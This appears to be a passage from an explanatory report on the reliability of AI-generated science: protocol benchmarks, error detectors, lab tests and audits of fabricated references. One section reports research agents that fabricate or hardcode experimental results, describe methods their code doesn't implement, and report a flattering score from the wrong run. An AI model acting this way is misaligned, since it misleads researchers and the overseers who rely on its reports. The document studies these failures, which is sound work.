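|---|---|---|
| 30 g in 150 ml | 20 g in 100 ml | Supported, as the concentration is the same |
| 60 °C | 60 °C | Supported |
| Filter the solution | No filtering | Not supported |
| Cool at 1 °C per hour | Cool at 0.1 °C per hour | Contradicted |
| Nothing | Cover the jar while it cools | Step left out |

A judge grading the whole sentence would probably choose "partial support", the same grade as for a harmless rounding error. But the cooling would take 40 hours instead of almost 17 days, and Lindqvist's article is about cooling rates. Averaging over the details would also mislead, because one wrong value can spoil an otherwise correct experiment.

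The missing cover shows why the checker has to compare the answer and the source in both directions. An ordinary support check starts from the claims in the answer, so it misses anything the answer omits. For a procedure, the checker also needs to list the source's steps in order and look for each one in the answer.

Each value also has to apply to the same material and equipment. In the Stanford study, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source it cited covered only biphasic devices, which send current both ways and need less energy. A checker looking only for a page about defibrillator doses would have accepted the citation.

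A procedure that matches its source exactly may still be unsuitable. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. Lindqvist's recipe, for example, might be accurate but too slow for a teacher who needs crystals by Friday.

In their large evaluations, Wu, Jeong, Onweller and their colleagues graded statements or citations, so their results don't give a rate for cited procedures. Checking procedures on that scale would take more work per citation and depend heavily on full texts. GPT-3.5's battery recipe would have been easy to check, because the review it cited contained no procedure.

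## How reliable are the experimental procedures that models write?

Comparing a procedure with its cited source shows whether the model reported the source correctly, but not whether the procedure works. Many procedures from chatbots come with no source, so someone has to judge the procedure itself, which is much harder than checking a reference.

Protocols are harder to check than references, which have one correct form, because several protocols can give the same result. A teacher can grow alum crystals by cooling a hot solution or by letting a cold one evaporate, so a protocol that differs from the published one may be just as good. Missing steps are also hard to judge, because scientists leave out tacit knowledge, which is what they expect any colleague to know. Few crystal recipes tell the reader to use a clean jar, for example, even though dirt can spoil the crystals. The final test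 of a protocol is to run the experiment, which may take weeks.

It also matters what is wrong with a procedure. If the chatbot tells the teacher to dissolve alum in cooking oil, the procedure is wrong because alum doesn't dissolve in oil. If it suggests standing the jar in a picnic cooler full of warm water, perhaps nobody has tested this, but it's a sensible way to slow the cooling. If it adds that Lindqvist published this method, it falsely presents an untested idea as established, even if the crystals grow well.

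### Comparison with a published protocol

The easiest test to run treats a published protocol as the correct answer and measures how closely the model's version matches it. Ordinary measures of text similarity mostly count shared words, so they can give a high score to a protocol with its steps in the wrong order. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called SCORE that compares the steps themselves.

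SciRecipe is a set of questions and answers about experimental protocols in 27 subfields of biology. It is based on about 12,000 protocols, which remained after cleaning a collection of more than 23,000 from *Nature Protocols*, Bio-protocol and protocols.io. GPT-5 Chat helped turn these protocols into questions and answers. The tasks include summarizing a protocol, planning an experiment, scaling it up and finding out why it failed. The answers break each step into an action, the objects it involves and its parameters, such as temperature or time.

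Leaving aside some rules about format and length, a protocol's score is:

step count × (order + content)

The step count score is 1 if the protocol has as many steps as the published one, and it falls to 0 when the numbers differ by about 60%. The order score is 1 if the actions come in the same sequence, even if the protocol either adds or omits some, and 0 otherwise. The content score is an average over the matching actions, each of which earns up to 1 point for the right objects and half a point for the right parameters. An action loses some of these points if it's far from its place in the published protocol. The total is the step count score multiplied by the sum of the other two, so a perfect match scores 1 × (1 + 1.5) = 2.5.

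Suppose a published protocol has five steps: weigh the alum, measure the water, dissolve the alum at 60 °C, cover the jar, and cool the solution at 0.1 °C per hour. A chatbot copies it exactly except that it cools at 1 °C per hour, ten times too fast. SCORE compares parameters by the pieces of text they share. If we split the text at the spaces, the two cooling rates share three of five distinct pieces, so the step loses only 0.2 points. Averaged over five steps, this lowers the total to 2.46, or 98% of the maximum. Sun and colleagues use pieces smaller than words, so the exact figure would differ. If the chatbot's only change is instead to measure the water before weighing the alum, which makes no difference to the crystals, the order score drops to 0 and the protocol can't score more than 60%.

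SCORE may still be useful for training, where it only has to be right on average. Sun and colleagues used it in the last of three training stages for Thoth, a small model based on Qwen3-8B. In this stage, Thoth wrote protocols and was trained to make high-scoring ones more likely. This raised its results by an average of 11 points out of 100 on measures of step count, order and content, and by 4 points on measures of text similarity. A model rewarded for text similarity instead of SCORE did 11 points worse than Thoth on step count, order and content.

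This is good evidence that training on SCORE improves what SCORE measures, but it doesn't show that the protocols would work better. Thoth averaged 52.1 across all nine measures, ChatGPT-4o 48.4 and GPT-5 only 32.8, slightly below Qwen3-8B before its protocol training. It's hard to believe that GPT-5 writes worse protocols than a small model with no special training. Sun and colleagues find that models designed to reason at length often write overly complex protocols, which may be annoying in a laboratory but aren't necessarily wrong.

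### Errors in single steps

Some tests check a protocol for errors without comparing it with a published one. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a request and a complete protocol and estimate how likely each step is to be wrong. The model, also called BioPRM, sorts errors into four types. The examples here use alum crystals.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
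|---|---|---|
| Action | The operation doesn't suit the task | Boil the solution dry instead of cooling it |
| Object | The material doesn't suit the operation | Hang the seed crystal in fresh water, which dissolves it |
| Parameter | A value or condition is wrong | Dissolve the alum at 2 °C |
| State | The step needs something that isn't ready | Hang the seed crystal, when no earlier step made one |

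Shao and colleagues took protocols from SciRecipe and from two of the websites it draws on, treated them as correct, and used language models to insert errors into copies. Two people with biological expertise reviewed each protocol the team collected itself, but nobody reviewed the SciRecipe protocols by hand. The test set contains 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps, of which 1,342 contain an error.

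Since 88.5% of the steps are correct, a program that approved every step would be 88.5% accurate but would find no errors. Two well-known models were less accurate than such a program.

| Model | Errors found | Share of warnings that were right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 70.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 67.2% | 92.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 56.6% | 41.3% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.6% | 35.7% | 86.1% |
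| Approving every step | 0% | – | 88.5% |

BioPRM found about 943 errors, missed about 399 and raised about 167 false alarms. The comparison with the other models isn't exact, because they probably didn't judge all the same steps. Their published figures are consistent only if about 9.5% of the steps they judged contained errors, compared with 11.5% for BioPRM.

BioPRM was best at recognizing wrong actions and worst at recognizing state errors, correctly identifying only 49% of them. Spotting a state error requires keeping track of what each earlier step produced. Writing a protocol requires the same, so models may often make this kind of error when they write one.

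BioPRM also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of planted errors that appeared in the test. The errors that models make when they write protocols may be quite different from planted ones. No protocol had more than seven steps, and parts of the same published document may have appeared in both the training and test data. Shao and colleagues also don't count an omitted optional detail as an error, which is fair to the writer but may not help a beginner.

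ProtocolQA, an older test of the same skill, consists of multiple-choice questions about protocols with planted errors. It is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from 2024. ProtocolQA was very difficult for models when it came out, according to *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), but their performance on LAB-Bench as a whole has since improved substantially.

Multiple-choice scores probably overstate models' ability, because recognizing the right answer in a list is easier than finding an error unaided. Laurent and colleagues replaced ProtocolQA with 125 harder questions. Experts took longer protocols, introduced an error that would clearly ruin the result, and described the failed experiment. The model has to identify that error without a list of options. Across the kinds of task that both sets cover, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new set.

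Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, built a test that also includes mistakes student teams made in protocols for iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Experts had marked and corrected these mistakes. They are a better guide than planted mistakes to what happens in a real laboratory, though students may not make the same ones as a language model. Li and colleagues report that LabCompiler, their system for repairing protocols and translating them into instructions for people and laboratory robots, corrected errors better than leading language models.

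### Expert grades

Experts can judge a protocol without comparing it to a single correct answer. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BioMARS*, describe a laboratory robot whose protocols come from language models. They asked for ten procedures, such as thawing cells or moving them to new dishes, for each of seven cell types, and graded the answers on a five-point scale.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
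| 5 | Fully detailed and accurate |
| 4 | Biologically sound, with minor omissions |
| 3 | Plausible idea with flawed logic |
| 2 | Vague or impossible to carry out |
| 1 | Incorrect, or not what the user asked for |

One question was how to change the liquid, or medium, in which a line of human liver cells grows. GPT-3.5 suggested throwing away dishes of healthy cells and starting again, and got a 1. DeepSeek-R1 proposed detaching the cells and spreading them over new dishes, a real procedure but the wrong one, and got a 2. With an added program that checked the logic of the steps, DeepSeek-R1 correctly explained how to rinse the cells and replace the medium but left out the temperature and carbon dioxide level. Qiu and colleagues gave this answer a 4. Adding a second program, which checked the biology, raised the grade to 5, and the final answer gave exact volumes and specified 37 °C and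 5% carbon dioxide.

A missing temperature matters more to some readers of a protocol than to others. For an experienced cell biologist the omission is minor, because the dish goes back into an incubator already set to the right temperature. A student who left the dish on the bench overnight could lose the cells. One reader might therefore give the protocol a 4 and another a 2, and reporting only the average would leave out that difference.

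Experts also disagree about which protocol is better. In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), three laboratory scientists ranked protocols from seven systems for 34 tasks, without knowing which system had written each one. They ranked the team's own system, ProtoPilot, first 71% of the time. The scientists agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.495 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. ProtoPilot's lead is large enough to be meaningful despite this disagreement, but small differences between the other systems may not be.

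In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried to capture some of experts' unstated knowledge. They work at Benchling, which makes software for keeping laboratory records. They found cases in which a scientist had changed a published protocol to suit a new experiment, and turned the changes into 149 questions with grading criteria. At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each question, and a language model graded the answers. All nine models tested had web access. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points, and the other eight earned between 34.1% and 47.1%.

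The models did fairly well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse when they needed an expert's sense of which approach was most likely to work. This fits the idea that tacit knowledge is a weak point, since scientists seldom write it down where a model could learn it. However, Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult questions and didn't give them to human scientists, so we can't tell how far 59.2% is from what a good scientist would score.

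### Simulated experiments

In a few areas, a computer can simulate a protocol. One is molecular cloning, in which scientists cut and join pieces of DNA to build a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria will copy. DNA can be written as a sequence of letters, so a program can work out what each cut or join would produce.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) used such a simulator to test eight models on 50 tasks taken from laboratory notebooks. Each model received a request and a list of available materials, and had up to two hours to write a protocol. The protocol passed if every step ran in the simulator and the result was a single product with the right sequence. Models could take any route that worked, so the test avoided the main weakness of comparing protocols with a published one.

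GPT-6 Astra did best, but only 27.0% of its attempts passed. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 19.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came last with 4.0%. Given ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once, which helps only if the scientist can tell which attempts are correct.

About two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra's failures involved primers, short pieces of DNA that mark where copying should start. Copying needs two primers that work at the same temperature and don't stick to each other. Models often picked primers that matched the right sequence but wouldn't work as a pair, a typical plausible error because each primer looks correct on its own. Sivakumar and colleagues report that failed plans usually seem complete and well reasoned, and that only someone who already knows what the experiment needs would notice the mistake.

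The simulator applies fixed rules, so it may reject a few protocols that a skilled scientist could make work and pass some that would fail with real materials. Still, with a pass rate of only 27.0%, a few errors wouldn't change the finding that most protocols failed.

BenchBench-Cloning also contains 15 tasks in which the model has to decide what DNA to build. In one, it had to choose the smallest set of plasmids that would show how a cell reads a gene after a stop signal. Models submitted 39 sets, and 38 of them contained the same four correctly built plasmids. None of the 39 contained the fifth, a control needed to rule out another explanation. Every step in those 38 submissions would have worked as written, but the experiment couldn't have answered the scientist's question.

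### Laboratory tests

Researchers rarely test the protocols that models write by carrying them out, and *PRISM* (2026) describes such tests as "the exception". Jiang and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests, on ProtoPilot, which writes a protocol, expands it into detailed instructions and then writes code for laboratory robots.

ProtoPilot's protocols produced two plasmids carrying genes for luciferase, an enzyme that makes some animals glow, and 15 of 16 planned variants of these genes. In a separate task, all 24 bacterial colonies that the team checked contained the expected DNA. The most difficult task was to assemble longer stretches of DNA, including the gene for a green fluorescent protein, and the first protocol failed at two stages. ProtoPilot revised the protocol after the team reported the results, and later experiments gave the correct sequences.

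ProtoPilot's protocols had averaged 94.7 out of 100 under an automated grading scheme across 294 tasks, but that high average didn't guarantee that a new protocol would work the first time. The protocol that failed worked after a revision, much as a human scientist's might.

These results cover only a few protocols. The 24 colonies came from one workflow, so they show that it worked consistently, not that 24 different protocols would work. The techniques are also standard, with many published descriptions. ProtoPilot could look up protocols and check its own work, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would do from memory.

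Qiu and colleagues also had their robot grow and transfer three types of cell, and compared its results with those of people doing the same work by hand. After 48 hours, cell viability did not differ significantly between the two groups. For two of the cell types, the robot's results varied 12–18% less. The robot followed established protocols with some adjustments for each cell type, so the results are mainly evidence that it handles cells well rather than that a model can devise a new method.

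A single experiment doesn't always show whether a protocol is sound. A good protocol can fail because of an old reagent or poor technique, and repeating the experiment in another laboratory would help rule that out. A protocol can also succeed despite an unnecessary step, and someone would have to run it without that step to find out.

### Chemistry and materials science

Most of this evidence comes from biology, and there is less for chemistry and materials science. Chemists have one advantage in finding errors, because atoms neither appear nor disappear in a reaction. A periodic table was enough to find the excess lithium in GPT-3.5's battery recipe and the lithium that didn't belong in its yttrium compound. But to check whether a furnace should be at 600 or 700 °C, a chemist has to consult published recipes or run the reaction.

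Comparing a model's figures with the literature can reveal a suspicious value without settling whether it's wrong. For example, the review *Artificial intelligence-driven circRNA vaccine development* describes protocols that ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave for using Taq polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA. Their enzyme concentrations differed from those in a published protocol. Laboratories use different amounts of enzyme, so the models' values could be fabricated, unusual but workable, or suited to another supplier's product. The review reasonably concludes that such protocols remain uncertain until they are tested by experiment.

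Vague instructions are another problem. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review of language models in chemistry, gives the example "heat gently". A chemist interprets this from experience, but a robot needs a specific temperature. If a model guesses one, readers may mistake it for part of the original instruction. The review recommends software that detects physically impossible or dangerous steps before any equipment moves. This would stop the worst guesses, but it would miss a safe temperature that is 50 °C too low.

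*Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* reports tests in which models operated a microscope that scans a surface with a very fine tip. Models that excelled at materials science questions operated the instrument poorly, and small changes in the wording of instructions affected their results. Some models also departed from their instructions. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can write or follow a procedure.

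Biologists report similar trouble with instrument details. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice*, a paper on the large-scale study of proteins, mentions that protocols a model writes from its own knowledge may contain invented details. The researchers therefore had a model write protocols from videos of scientists explaining their work. People who compared ten of these protocols with the laboratory's own rated them 4.1 out of 5 on average. They didn't rate protocols written without video, so we can't tell how much the videos helped.

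### False claims of publication

The tests detect different faults. None is designed to check whether a procedure was published, though comparing it with a published protocol comes close.

| Test | A wrong procedure | A sensible but untested one | One falsely presented as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a published protocol | Often detects it, but may barely mark down a wrong number | Tends to mark it down as if it were wrong | Detects it only if the comparison is with the cited source |
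| Search for errors in single steps | Detects errors like those in its training | Should accept it, but can't confirm that it works | Doesn't detect it |
| Expert grades | Detects errors that an expert would notice | Can accept it, but can't confirm that it works | Detects it only if the expert looks up the source |
| Simulation | Detects errors covered by the simulator's rules | Accepts it if it obeys the rules | Doesn't detect it |
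| Laboratory test | Usually detects it | Shows whether it works | Doesn't detect it |

Running the experiment is the most convincing test of a procedure, but it can't reveal a false claim that the procedure was published. If the teacher's crystals grow well in the picnic cooler, the teacher has more reason to believe that Lindqvist invented the method, although Lindqvist never used a cooler. Expert grading can be adapted to check for such false claims. In *BioMARS 2.0*, experts graded 376 protocols against a checklist drawn from the source documents and deducted points for operations and conditions that didn't match.

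Falsely claiming that a procedure was published can do harm even when the procedure is sensible. Scientists who know a method is untested will probably try it on a small sample first. If they believe it comes from a published paper, they may go straight to the real samples, and if the experiment fails, they may blame the samples or their own technique before doubting the protocol.

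## Do AI research agents describe experiments they did not run?

In an AI research agent, a language model plans a study, writes and runs the code or operates the instruments, and then writes the paper. Unlike a protocol written for people, which describes work that somebody may do later, this paper reports work the agent has supposedly already done. The paper can describe an experiment and give results even if the experiment never took place.

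Auditors check whether an agent ran the experiments it describes by comparing its paper with the code, data and computer logs from its work. Most have studied agents that do computer science, where an experiment is a program that anyone with the right files can rerun.

### The 80% figure

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collects 201 research topics from workshops at three leading machine learning conferences. Its agent takes a topic, proposes an idea, plans a study, runs the experiments and writes a paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the experiments using the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

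The study's best-known finding, that coding agents produce "fabricated or invalidated" results in 80% of cases, is based on only 10 experimental tasks. Chen and colleagues tested ideas and proposals on all 201 topics, but ran experiments on only 10 that they had picked as suitable. In 8 of the 10, the reported results came from synthesized or placeholder data, according to an automated judge that could read the code. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%, and the figure covers only one agent.

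In one case, a human reviewer noticed that a paper's R² scores, which measure how well predictions fit the data, were unrealistic. The automated judge also rejected the results after inspecting the code. Chen and colleagues then checked the logs and found that the agent had failed to run the experiment and had instead generated simulated results, which the paper presented as its findings.

The agent's instructions included the line "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data." They also required a script that ran without errors, figures with data points, and a table comparing the new method with existing ones. They included no guidance on what to do if the experiment proved impossible.

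Chen and colleagues also examined ten papers from their own agent and ten from AI Scientist-v2, a research agent from Sakana AI. This time, people verified the faults that the automated judges had found. More than half of each system's papers contained faked results, and more than half described methods that the code didn't implement. Almost all of AI Scientist-v2's papers had both faults.

### Ignoring evidence and inventing it

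An agent can also run a real experiment and disregard the outcome. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on problems in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In one problem, the agent had to identify the ions in a solution by choosing which tests to run on a limited sample. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with published weights.

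According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label each step in 619 of these tasks as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a change of belief and so on. In 68% of the transcripts, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it. Contrary evidence led it to revise a belief in only 26%.

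The last figure is a share of all transcripts, including any in which the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. Science News describes it as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence, which wrongly implies that they disregarded such evidence three times out of four. Ignoring a result didn't always do harm. Agents did so most often (in 82% of transcripts) in routine procedures such as molecular simulation, where the best agents solved nearly all of the simpler tasks.

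Ignoring evidence is different from inventing it. Suppose an agent grows one batch of alum crystals with stirring and one without, and the stirred crystals turn out cloudy. The agent ignores evidence if it still concludes that stirring makes crystals clearer. It would be inventing evidence if it had never grown the stirred batch but reported that eleven of twelve crystals came out clear.

An auditor can catch an invented result by looking for it in the log. To catch an ignored result, the auditor has to check how each result in the log is treated in the paper, because every number in the paper may be accurate. Ríos-García and colleagues didn't count invented results, so their 68% is not a rate of fabrication.

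Agents sometimes report a real result for the wrong program. In an audit of AI-written papers, *ScientistOne* reports that AI Scientist-v2 claimed a score of 25.39 for a program that had scored 22.79. The higher score came from a variant that the agent had tested along the way.

### Comparing papers with code and logs

An auditor can read the code to see whether it does what the paper describes, or run it again to see whether it gives the reported numbers. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Text* that both checks are necessary. For example, a script that just prints "94% accurate" will give the same result on every run, so only reading the code would expose it. But reading the code can't show whether a genuine program produced the number in the paper.

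Shen and colleagues examined 188 projects by AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve published AI models. They couldn't verify 92 of them, mostly because datasets or trained models were unavailable. Of the other 96, 28 had at least one problem in the code. In ten projects, the algorithm in the code differed substantially from the one in the report, and in seven, test data or answers had leaked into the program's training or tuning. Only one project had results written directly into the code, and none had a made-up dataset.

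Reruns reproduced the reported numbers for only 33 of the 96 projects, and eight of those 33 had a problem in the code. But a failed rerun doesn't prove fabrication. For example, one project fell short of its reported score because a file that should have contained a trained model contained a web page.

These checks are hard to automate. Shen and colleagues built a program, ReAgent, to do both. Its published accuracy figures imply that it found 23 of the 28 projects with problems in the code but also flagged 16 sound ones.

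In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three programming agents each write 39 papers on computer science topics. They then manually compared all 117 papers with the code and logs.

| Agent and model | Papers that don't match the record | Experiments planned per paper | Hours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 31% | 10.6 | 13.0 |
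| Kimi Code, Kimi K2.5 | 77% | 13.2 | 4.1 |

These rates include wrong settings as well as wrong results, so they overstate how often the agents invented an experiment. One Claude Code paper reported tests on 87 benchmark programs, but the record supported only 20. For a computer vision paper, Kimi Code wrote the scores into its code in advance and produced the "results" of each run by picking random values close to them. Several other analyses in that paper had no supporting code or logs.

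The audit in *ScientistOne* covers 15 papers from each of five research systems, all running on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Reported score reproduced | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |

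The Google researchers who ran the audit also built ScientistOne. They had to adapt the other systems to unfamiliar tasks, which probably hurt AI Scientist-v2 most, and some scores failed to reproduce because of technical problems such as missing files. DeepScientist's results are still informative, because its scores were nearly always right but its descriptions of how it got them were mostly wrong. Even ScientistOne wrote one paper about "LLM-guided evolutionary search" although the program behind the paper never called a language model.

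In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers to review 140 papers by their own research agent. The volunteers had access to the agent's code, logs and raw output. They flagged 39 papers (28%) for integrity problems, a category that also includes false references and mathematical errors. Only 47 of the 282 reviews contained a flag, so at least 31 of the 39 papers had a flag from just one reviewer. Since most of the 140 papers had two or three reviewers, this suggests that people with full access to the record still miss problems or disagree about them.

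### Has the problem shrunk?

Claude Code offers the closest comparison over time. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported results that weren't real in 8 of 10 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, about a year later, 12 of its 39 papers didn't match the record, even though Zhang and colleagues also counted wrong settings as mismatches. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the conditions changed along with the model. Zhang and colleagues' agents designed their own experiments and had information about how much time and computing power was available. They could also leave a note explaining why they had skipped an impossible step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more manageable tasks and clearer instructions.

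The best agents probably invent results less often than agents did in 2025, and Codex did so rarely, if at all. But Kimi Code's rate in 2026 was about as high as Claude Code's in 2025. Inaccurate descriptions of methods also remain common, even from agents whose numbers are mostly real. None of these audits covers agents released after spring 2026, so they can't show whether the newest ones do better.

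### Possible causes

The logs that Chen and colleagues examined give the most direct evidence for pressure to complete the task. The agent often invented results after a program had crashed or when software was missing. The researchers suspect that it has learned to favor output that looks complete, much as tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing. Kimi Code fits this idea, because it planned the most experiments and spent the least time on each paper.

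Three agents are too few to establish a pattern, though, and letting agents skip steps or report negative results doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues banned invented results and let agents skip impossible steps, but also told them to carry out the whole plan. Tang and colleagues accept negative results as complete papers, which should reduce the pressure to report a success, but their reviewers still flagged more than a quarter of the papers. A better test would give one agent matching sets of possible and impossible experiments and compare how often it invents results in each.

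Agents may also fail to replace placeholder data. Programmers often use made-up numbers to test a script before the real data is ready, and an agent may do the same and later treat those numbers as results. Chen and colleagues counted placeholder and synthesized data together, so their count doesn't show how many of the eight cases began this way. Kimi Code's computer vision paper is hard to explain as an oversight, because the code produced a different score for each supposed run.

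The evidence is stronger that lost context leads to false descriptions of methods. AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its paper in separate phases, and the model can't access the program's logic when it writes the paper. *ScientistOne* reports that the model made up names for algorithms and based its descriptions on general information about the experiment. In AI Scientist-v2, by contrast, the writing stage receives summaries from every stage of the research and can choose a flattering score from the wrong one. All five systems in the *ScientistOne* audit used the same model, so their design must account for much of the difference between them. Lost context doesn't explain why Kimi Code wrote its scores into the code, though, because it did so before writing the paper.

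Graders that see only the paper miss invented results. Zhang and colleagues used an automated reviewer that reads manuscripts without the code. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.59 for human papers accepted by a leading machine learning conference and 5.34 for rejected ones. Language models that could also read the code and logs scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower, though they were different reviewers and may simply have been stricter. In MLR-Bench, the automated judge with access to the code found more invented results than the human reviewers, who mainly read the papers.

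Such graders could also encourage fabrication if developers used their scores to train or choose between agents, because an invented result would score as high as a real one. None of these studies tested whether that happens.

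## How many fabricated references have entered the published literature?

Published estimates differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 fabricated references entered four large collections of papers in 2025. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*, report 4,046 in biomedical papers from just over three years. Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, led both this audit and the test of 26 models on missing references. Both figures could be roughly right, because the two teams counted differently.

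### From reference lists to a count

An auditor first uses software to extract the reference list from each paper. This is easy if the publisher supplies a structured file, but in a PDF the software has to detect where each reference begins and ends. The software then picks out each reference's title, authors and year, and searches for the title in databases such as OpenAlex and Crossref. If the closest title is similar enough, the reference counts as matched. People or further programs then review the unmatched references.

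Xu and colleagues, who audited conference papers as well as surveying researchers, and Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, use the same measure of similarity. It depends on how many single characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title)

Both teams set the cut-off at 0.9. The title of Lindqvist's invented article, "Cooling rate and crystal size in potassium alum", has 47 characters. Writing "potash" instead of "potassium" takes four changes, so the similarity is 1 − 4/47 ≈ 0.91 and the reference counts as matched. Writing "clarity" instead of "size" takes six changes and makes the title 50 characters long, so the similarity is 1 − 6/50 = 0.88 and the software wrongly flags the reference.

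A lower cut-off would flag fewer real references by mistake but miss more invented titles. Xu and colleagues chose theirs by comparing references in published papers with references written by language models. Only 0.4% of those in published papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those from models.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

Fabricated references are so rare in print that even a very accurate checker raises mostly false alarms. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references and ultimately counted 4,046 fabrications. A program that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in a thousand would raise about 97,000 false alarms. Even if it also caught every fabrication, only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. Topaz told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the project's hardest technical problem.

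A study by İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, shows how misleading an unreviewed count can be. İlter ran 5,514 references from 50 surveys of AI research through an automated checker and reported that 17.0% were "phantoms". But by İlter's own breakdown, 78.5% of the phantoms were real works whose details the software had garbled while reading the PDF. Another 16.4% had broken DOIs, some of which the software had cut short. That leaves 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, that resembled nothing in the databases, and some of those may be reports or web pages that the databases don't cover. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

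Sometimes a reference looks wrong because of an error in the publisher's data. For *Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of computing education papers, two researchers examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the cited work. In 229 of these, the printed paper gave the correct details, and the mistake was in the copy stored in the publisher's digital library.

Checking flagged references by hand removes most false alarms but takes a lot of work. Sixteen members of Xu and colleagues' team spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged references and confirmed that 739 were invalid. The computing education audit confirmed 30 fabrications among 464 candidates. Sakai and colleagues flagged 2,950 papers and confirmed a false reference in 295. Of the papers they flagged, only 5% of those with one flagged reference contained a false one, compared with 61% of those with four and all ten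 of those with nine or more.

Ready-made tools also flag many sound references. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references they had already checked by hand. The tools caught between 18 and 32 of the 33 problematic references but wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound ones. RefChecker, which caught the most problematic references, wrongly flagged half of the sound ones.

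### An estimate from the rise in unmatched references

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and found a matching title for 95.1% of them in Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex. They then had a language model remove entries that weren't academic works and correct badly parsed titles, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 1.54%. That left about 1.7 million references, too many to check by hand. A Google Scholar search then removed some more. Their method avoids deciding whether each reference is real.

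Even before ChatGPT existed, some references matched nothing in the databases because of typing errors, odd formatting or missing records. The unmatched share was fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues treat the old level as the normal rate of error and attribute the excess to language models. For example, if 60 of every 10,000 references matched nothing before 2023 and 99 matched nothing in August 2025, the excess would be 39 in 10,000, or 0.39%. This method estimates how many references the models invented, but it can't show which of the 99 those were.

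| Collection | Contents | Excess, August 2025 | Estimated fabrications that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

PubMed Central, a free archive of full articles, accounts for almost two-thirds of the monthly total because it's so large. Its figure of 8,140 is also the least direct because Zhao and colleagues extrapolated it from a random tenth of the archive's papers, so the excess in the sample was only about 800 references. The data end in August 2025, and the total of 146,932 for the year assumes that the trend continued for another four months.

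The estimate depends on ordinary errors staying at their old level. If authors now cite more works that the databases don't cover, some of the excess references are real. The method also misses some fabricated references, because it counts a real title with invented authors as matched, along with any false title that Google Scholar lists as cited by several papers. Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound, which is probably right unless citing habits have changed a great deal.

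### Which papers and authors

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that most false references sit in a small number of very bad papers, as they would if a few careless or dishonest authors were responsible. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references match nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half match nothing rose by only 0.1. SSRN is a partial exception, with rises of 7.4 and 2.0 points.

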